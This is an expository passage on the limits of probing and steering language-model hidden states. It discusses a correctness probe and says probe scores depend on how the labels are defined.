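Steering is another way to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Subhnil and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues, who pushed the hidden states of two models along the direction found by a correctness probe. The probe could detect likely errors, but steering did not consistently raise accuracy.

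An unsuccessful probe is also weak evidence, because the information may be in another layer or token, or in a form that the classifier can't extract. In another study that Subhnil and colleagues cite, some hidden directions changed a model's output even though three decoding methods couldn't read the answer from them.

A probe's scores also depend on how its labels are defined. A perfect probe for the final answer would give step 3 of the running example a high score, because the trace ends in 98. A probe for intermediate answers would give step 1 a low score, although its sum is correct. Neither score would mean that the model had misclassified the step.
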